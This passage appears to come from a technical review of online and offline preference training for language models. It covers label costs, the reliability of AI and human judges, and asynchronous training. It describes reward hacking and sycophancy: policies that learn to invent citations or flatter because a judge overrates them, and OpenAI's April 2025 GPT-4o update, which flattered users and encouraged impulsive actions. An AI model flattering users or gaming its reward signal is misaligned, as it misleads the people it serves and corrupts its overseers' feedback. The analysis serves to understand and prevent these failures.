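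The experiment's design could also explain the result. The offline version chose its pairs from 64 responses to each prompt, while the online version had only 16. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the online policy probably had worse examples to learn from. The benchmarks also tested skills such as reading comprehension, knowledge of Danish idioms and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Preference learning may do little to improve these, even if it makes answers more pleasant to read. Zhang and colleagues call the result "suggestive" because it covers one language, one online method and a reduced number of samples.

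The offline pairs in this experiment were EuroLLM's own responses, so they were on-policy when training began. Zhang and colleagues repeated the offline training with responses from aya-3B, another multilingual model, and concluded that a model learns better from its own text. When they trained on all seven main languages together, the average gain was about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own responses and 0.2 points with aya-3B's. Training on aya-3B's responses gave better results in Danish and Italian and worse results in the other five languages. Because aya-3B is also a much smaller model, its responses may have been worse as well as off-policy, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the smaller average gain.

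Other research from 2025 also questions whether on-policy data are always best for DPO. According to Zhang and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred responses matters most, while Geng and colleagues found that the gap in quality between the two responses drives the improvement. *SIMPLEMIX*, discussed above, found that a mixture of existing responses and the model's own worked best. On-policy sampling helps under any of these accounts if it produces better preferred responses or more instructive contrasts. If the policy's two answers are equally mediocre, the policy may learn more from a good answer from another source.

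Online training is especially expensive when each response involves many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. They began with Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned it on 33,000 successful searches by stronger models, and then had it attempt each task several times. A language model scored the attempts. They paired the best two with the worst two, which gave about 21,000 preference pairs, and used these for one stage of offline DPO.

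WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size, used online reinforcement learning. The two finished level, with three wins each:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
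| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

This shows that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but the comparison is not controlled, because the two agents learned from different data. Fine-tuning on good examples accounts for most of OffSeeker's performance, and DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points. The effect of online training can vary widely between agents. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, it raised the score of WebSailor-v2, an agent with 30 billion parameters, from 28.3 to 44.1, but lowered that of DeepDive-9B from 15.7 to 15.1.

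Zhou and colleagues also found that 50 steps of online training with GRPO required about $350 of web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They give the search cost of their own offline training as zero, but this excludes the searches used to build the dataset. Because the $350 paid for searches rather than preference labels, offline training would save much less for a chatbot that answers from memory.

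### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares hybrid and from-scratch training on the same language model with the same number of labels. The bandit simulation by Bose and colleagues comes closest, but it involved no language model. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, none of which started with a dataset and then added new labels to it.

The experiment by Xiong and colleagues could be extended to fill this gap. Every run would use the same base model, prompts, oracle and total of 77,000 labels:

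| Run | Old labels | New labels | Source of the newly generated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 77,000 | 0 | None |
| Offline with pseudo-labels | 77,000 | 0 | Current policy |
| Delayed labelling | 25,000 | 52,000 | Base model |
| Hybrid | 25,000 | 52,000 | Current policy |
| From scratch | 0 | 77,000 | Current policy |

The difference between delayed labelling and the hybrid run would show how much it helps to compare responses from an improved policy. The offline run with pseudo-labels would show how much of the gain is possible without new labels. To make the last two runs comparable, both should use the same training method, the same batch size after the start and the same rule for choosing pairs.

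The from-scratch run should also record its performance throughout, to show how many new labels the old ones replaced. Suppose it needs 64,500 new labels to match the hybrid run's final performance. The hybrid run used 52,000 new labels and 25,000 old ones, so the old labels replaced 12,500 new ones, and each was worth half a new label on average. If the from-scratch run caught up with fewer than 52,000 labels, the old dataset would have made the hybrid run less efficient. If it still had not caught up after 77,000, an old label would be worth more than a new one on average.

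The answer will depend on the dataset, so the experiment should include several. If the old data are pairs of the base model's responses, labelled by the same oracle, the hybrid run would differ little from the from-scratch one. A dataset with responses from a stronger model would test whether old labels can replace a long search for good answers. A dataset with labels from different raters would test how much disagreement the hybrid algorithm can tolerate.

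Each run would need to be repeated several times, since a difference as small as the 0.08 between multi-step RSO and the hybrid algorithm could easily come from chance. A judge that supplied none of the training labels, preferably a group of people, should also compare the final policies, taking response length into account. Otherwise, the run with the most new labels might win only because it had the most training on the labeling oracle's preferences.

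## Who supplies the new labels, what do they cost, and what if they are wrong?

In nearly all of the experiments above, the oracle was a reward model or another language model, which produces each label within seconds and at very little cost. People are slower and more expensive, but they are usually the ones the finished model has to please. The choice of oracle affects how many rounds of labelling a developer can afford and which mistakes the new labels can correct.

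### The price of a label

As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a leading language model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 50,000 labels cost between $50,000 and $500,000 from people and less than $500 from a language model.

Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) derived its human price from Google's rates for text classification. Its AI price covers running the judge twice, with the responses in opposite orders, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. *HRLAIF* (2024) counted three annotators per pair, and *Balancing the Budget* (2025) used a human price from 2021. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports actual spending, but for labelling TikTok comments for hate speech, which takes less reading than comparing two long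 answers.

| Source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 per pair | ¥0.32 per prompt with nine responses |
| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Lambert | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 |

Nine responses make 36 pairs, so the AI judge in the second row costs less than ¥0.01 per pair. In every row, a human label costs at least ten times as much as an AI label.

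Even AI labels can cost more than training on them. In *Balancing the Budget*, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on hardware that rents for $1.75 an hour, or about $0.0002 per example. The paper gives $0.00001, which doesn't match its other figures, but labels still cost more at the corrected figure. The comparison leaves out the cost of generating responses, which an online algorithm has to do throughout training.

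### Noisy people and biased judges

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Averaging over many labels reduces noise but not bias.

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports that people agreed with each other on 69% of comparisons between summaries, and that ChatGPT agreed with people on 63%. If one summary in each pair is really better and people make mistakes independently, 69% agreement means that each person is right about 81% of the time. A majority of three people would then be right 90% of the time, and a majority of five 95%. Asking one AI judge five times helps much less, because a judge that favors longer answers will probably pick the longer one every time.

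People's mistakes are not fully independent, though. Lambert lists biases that labellers can share, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and agreement with the user's opinions. A majority vote doesn't remove a bias that most of the voters have.

AI judges and reward models can do well on pairs of answers where the better one is known. Zhang and colleagues tested several on m-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark of such pairs. Qwen3.6-35B, a language model acting as judge, picked the better answer 90.8% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the Skywork reward model, 81.1% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 78.9% for Magistral Small.

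Those scores describe a fixed set of pairs, but judges can disagree about a newly trained policy's responses. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen and Magistral to compare aya-3B before and after preference learning. In English, the trained version won 55.5% of comparisons with Qwen as judge but only 47.4% with Magistral, so the judges disagreed about whether training had helped. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO model had a win rate of 83% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with an older version of GPT-4 as judge, but just over 60% with GPT-4o.

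Each kind of oracle has a different weakness on unfamiliar responses. A reward model must extrapolate from the pairs it was fitted to. A general language model was trained on a much wider range of text, but Lambert notes that such judges are inconsistent and rate their own responses above those of other models, which is a problem if the policy is related to the judge. *HRLAIF* found that a basic AI judge labelled problem-solving prompts much less accurately than open questions, and that splitting the judgement into several stages improved overall accuracy by 9.75%. People can check facts and follow an argument, but comparing two proofs takes an expert. Lambert says buyers have to book labelling for mathematics and code weeks ahead.

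### Combining people and AI judges

A developer can have an AI judge label most pairs and use human labels only where they help most. *RLTHF* (2025) tested this on two public preference datasets. It started with AI labels, added human labels for a targeted 6–7% of pairs, trained a reward model on the result and used that model to relabel the full dataset. DPO on the relabelled data gave a higher win rate than DPO on the fully human-labelled data. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs worked less well.

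If a human label costs $1 and an AI label $0.01, human labels for 10,000 pairs cost $10,000, while AI labels for all of them plus human labels for 7% cost $800. The cheaper dataset could do better partly because a reward model averages over many noisy labels. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the final policies, and an AI judge may share some preferences with the AI labeller.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes another way to combine human annotators and AI judges. The AI judges received the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples. Later stages added judges that could search the web. The human guidelines also covered the use of language models, so a "human" label may come partly from an AI.

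How much label errors matter depends on the training algorithm. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) made pseudo-labels with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The probe needed 500 original labels, while the baseline used 50,000. IPO, a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever wider one, did better with the probe's labels than with the original ones. In a small human evaluation, IPO with the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons against the baseline. DPO did worse with the probe's labels and was the method most sensitive to label noise.

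### What developers report

The two best-known early pipelines, for Claude and Llama 2, collected human labels throughout. For Claude, Anthropic's crowdworkers marked the better of two answers on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer they preferred. For Llama 2, Meta added about 1.4 million new pairs to its open-source ones, according to Xiong and colleagues. Lambert counts 14 stages in that collection, which would average about 100,000 new pairs per stage.

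Later pipelines are harder to classify. According to Lambert, Ai2's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 use DPO. They are offline only if the set of pairs stayed fixed. He says several of NVIDIA's Nemotron models use online RLHF, with both human comparisons and feedback from language models. If NVIDIA fits a reward model to its HelpSteer collections of human comparisons and then freezes it, these runs are offline in the sense used here.

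OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI doesn't say when it collects the labels used for these signals.

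| Models | Method | Source of labels | New labels during training? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Crowdworkers | Yes, about weekly | Fully online |
| Llama 2 | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Open-source pairs, then new human labels | Yes, in 14 stages | Hybrid |
| Tülu 3, Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 | DPO | Not stated by Lambert | Not stated by Lambert | Offline if the pairs were fixed |
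| Nemotron models | "Online RLHF" | People and language models | Not stated by Lambert | Unclear |
| GPT-4o | Reinforcement learning with several signals | Several, including ChatGPT users | Not stated by OpenAI | Unclear |

Whether training counts as offline or hybrid can also depend on whether we consider a single run or a series of runs. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each update used feedback on earlier versions, the series would resemble hybrid learning with rounds lasting months, even if every run were offline.

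Developers have a commercial reason to say little about their preference data. Lambert writes that much of the industry sees human preference data as a major competitive advantage, and that nobody outside the companies knows how they balance human and AI labels for their latest models.

### Waiting for people

Human labels usually arrive in batches. Lambert describes an example six-week contract for about $500,000, with weekly deliveries. The developer and the data company spend the first weeks agreeing on what counts as a good answer, and the developer discards a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. The developer hopes the labels will visibly improve the model by week four or five. If they don't, the labellers keep comparing responses from a model that the developer doesn't trust.

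The developer also has to keep a working copy of the current model available to the labellers. Postponing the work is difficult because data companies schedule their staff weeks or months ahead. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that they never use in a final model.

For a given number of labels, smaller batches mean more rounds, and every round has fixed costs. If N is the number of labels, p the price of each, T the number of rounds and F the cost of running a round, the total is

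N × p + T × F.

Suppose a human label costs $2 and a round costs $5,000 in staff time and computing. Going from five rounds to ten adds $25,000, so the extra rounds have to save at least 12,500 labels to pay for themselves. With an AI judge at $0.01 per label, 12,500 labels cost only $125. More rounds are then worthwhile only if they cost almost nothing, as they might in an automated system, or if they improve the final model.

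People could, in principle, label in very small rounds. The online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues collected 64 labels at a time, so 20,000 labels take about 310 rounds. If 64 people worked at once and each comparison took five minutes, the labelling would take about 26 hours. But 64 people would have to be available at every moment, working in shifts, and the model would have to produce the next responses as soon as they finished.

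Leaving hardware idle for about a day while labels are collected costs much less than the labels. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for training and 8 for generating responses in most of their experiments. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, leaving all 40 idle for 26 hours costs about $3,100, compared with $40,000 for 20,000 labels at $2 each. Leaving them idle for a week would cost about $20,000, so a developer who gets labels weekly needs other work for the machines.

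### Generating and training at the same time

Training involves waiting even if the oracle supplies labels instantly. *DORA* (2026) divides each step into generating responses, scoring them and updating the policy. In synchronous training, a step can't begin until every response from the previous step is complete. If 63 responses each take 20 seconds and one takes two minutes, most of the generating hardware is idle for 100 seconds.

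Asynchronous systems generate responses and update the policy at the same time on separate machines. This keeps the hardware busy, but some responses come from an outdated policy. *DORA* limits the delay by requiring

v(θ) − v(w) ≤ K,

where v is a version number, θ is the policy in training and w is the policy that generated the response. With K = 4, training can use responses from up to four versions ago. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) found training stable when the generating machines received new weights every one to four steps.

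Longer delays can cause problems for algorithms such as PPO. According to *Part II* (2025), which describes a system called ROLL Flash, outdated responses can bias the updates and make the policy collapse. One remedy is to ignore the gradient from any token whose probability has changed too much since the old policy generated it.

*OPPO* (2025) aims to speed up training by starting to score a response while the policy is still generating it. It also starts a few more responses than it needs, trains on those that finish first and carries the slow ones into the next step.

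DPO works with longer delays, such as the 100 steps between refreshes in the mathematics experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues. *Humanline* (2025) samples for DPO in rounds because sampling at every step was slower, cost more and gave worse results. If an update takes 30 seconds, 100 updates take 50 minutes, which is enough time for a person to compare two answers. But that delay may be too long for tasks other than mathematics.

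These remedies deal with outdated responses but not with late labels. When labels arrive late, the reward model has to extrapolate to the kind of response the policy has started to give.

### Repeating an experiment

Other researchers can download an offline dataset and train on the same labels. An online run is harder to repeat, because a small difference early on leads to different responses, and the old labels don't apply to them. If the oracle is an openly available reward model, repeating the run takes only computing time. A commercial AI judge may have changed or disappeared by then, and if people supplied the labels, researchers have to hire annotators again.

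Default contract terms often prohibit the buyer from publishing the results. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and a description of how its developers collected them.

### When does a starting dataset pay for itself?

A starting dataset pays if it costs less than the new labels it saves, assuming that both runs reach the same quality:

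old pairs × price per old pair < new labels saved × price per new label.

Suppose 100,000 old pairs reduce the number of new labels needed from 50,000 to 30,000, and each new label costs $2. Avoiding 20,000 new labels saves $40,000, so the old pairs are worth at most $0.40 each. If an AI judge supplies the labels at $0.01 each, the saving is only $200, and the old pairs are worth at most $0.002 each.

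The price of the old pairs should include the work of cleaning them and removing unsuitable ones, so even a free public dataset costs something. But fewer new labels may also mean fewer rounds. If labellers deliver 10,000 labels a week, needing 20,000 fewer saves two weeks.

The last old pairs can be worth much less than the first, so the average value per pair can be misleading. Suppose the first 25,000 old pairs save 14,000 new labels and the other 75,000 save only 6,000. At $2 per new label, the first group is worth $1.12 per pair and the second $0.16. If old pairs cost $0.30 each, buying all 100,000 saves a net $10,000, but buying only the first 25,000 saves $20,500.

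It is hard to predict how many new labels an existing dataset will save, because no experiment has measured this for a language model. If the model learns the wrong preferences from the dataset, it can even need more new labels than it would without the dataset.

### Errors that new labels correct, and errors that they repeat

Suppose the base model rarely cites sources, but the ones it cites are usually real, so labellers prefer answers with citations. A reward model fitted to their verdicts gives citations a high score. During training, the policy cites more and more, and eventually invents sources. A frozen reward model keeps rewarding these too. One batch of new labels from people who look up the sources would reveal the problem, and the next reward model could penalise invented citations.

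If the labellers don't look up the sources, they will approve of the invented ones too, and the new labels will confirm the mistake. So new labels can correct the reward model's errors in estimating the oracle's preferences, but not the oracle's own errors.

More labels also don't reduce an oracle's bias. They only help the algorithm estimate the oracle's preferences more precisely. Suppose an AI judge overvalues flattery by 0.2. With η = 0.1, the optimal policy for that judge multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e², or about 7.4. If the base model flatters 10% of the time, the trained policy does so 45% of the time.

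An offline dataset labelled by the same judge would teach the model to flatter too. But a live judge can also reward mistakes that hardly appear in the original data. Suppose one base-model response in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge overrate the response by 1. A starting dataset of 5,000 pairs would contain about one such response, probably too few to learn from. If an online algorithm comes across the phrase, the judge keeps rewarding it and the model uses it more often. With η = 0.1, the phrase could end up in 69% of responses. Searching for rare good answers therefore also turns up rare answers that the judge overrates. Zhang and colleagues blamed this kind of feedback loop for the poor result of online DPO in Danish.

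Checking the judge against human labels costs much less than replacing it with them. If the judge picks the flattering answer in 70% of pairs and people pick it in 50%, 100 human labels would show the difference clearly, because their standard error is 5 points. At Lambert's prices, those labels cost roughly $100 to $1,000. The check has to use responses from the current policy, because the judge may do well on the base model's responses and badly on later ones.

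### When the raters' standards change

An oracle's preferences can also change during training. In the contracts that Lambert describes, the first weeks are for calibration, so labelers may follow different instructions in week one than in week five. AI judges change when a developer switches to a newer model, as happened between the early and late stages of *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

If raters get used to better answers and become stricter about all of them, their scores and thumbs-up ratings drift, but their comparisons stay the same, because a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. Comparisons do change if raters start to weigh qualities differently, for example by caring more about brevity. An algorithm that pools all its labels then learns a mixture of the old and new standards.

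Mixing some of the first week's pairs into later batches can reveal this. Suppose two labels for the same pair normally agree 73% of the time. If agreement falls to 60% on 200 repeated pairs, the drop is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

### What happened with GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

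OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

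A small example shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main reward by 0.5 and raises its user-feedback reward by 0.4. Adding user feedback to the main reward still leaves flattery with a net penalty of 0.1. Cutting the main reward's weight to 70% without adding user feedback leaves a penalty of 0.35. Making both changes gives flattery a net reward of 0.05, so training begins to encourage it.

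OpenAI published no experiment that removed the user feedback and kept the other changes, so its account doesn't show how much that feedback contributed to the problem. It also doesn't show that online learning was the cause, since the same ratings, collected in advance and used in an offline run, would have had the same bias. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

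OpenAI's tests before release didn't prevent the launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but that test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so it probably shared the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

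After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including more user feedback, for two days and concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. User feedback had probably worsened the problem in training, but it was also part of the evidence that led OpenAI to withdraw the update.
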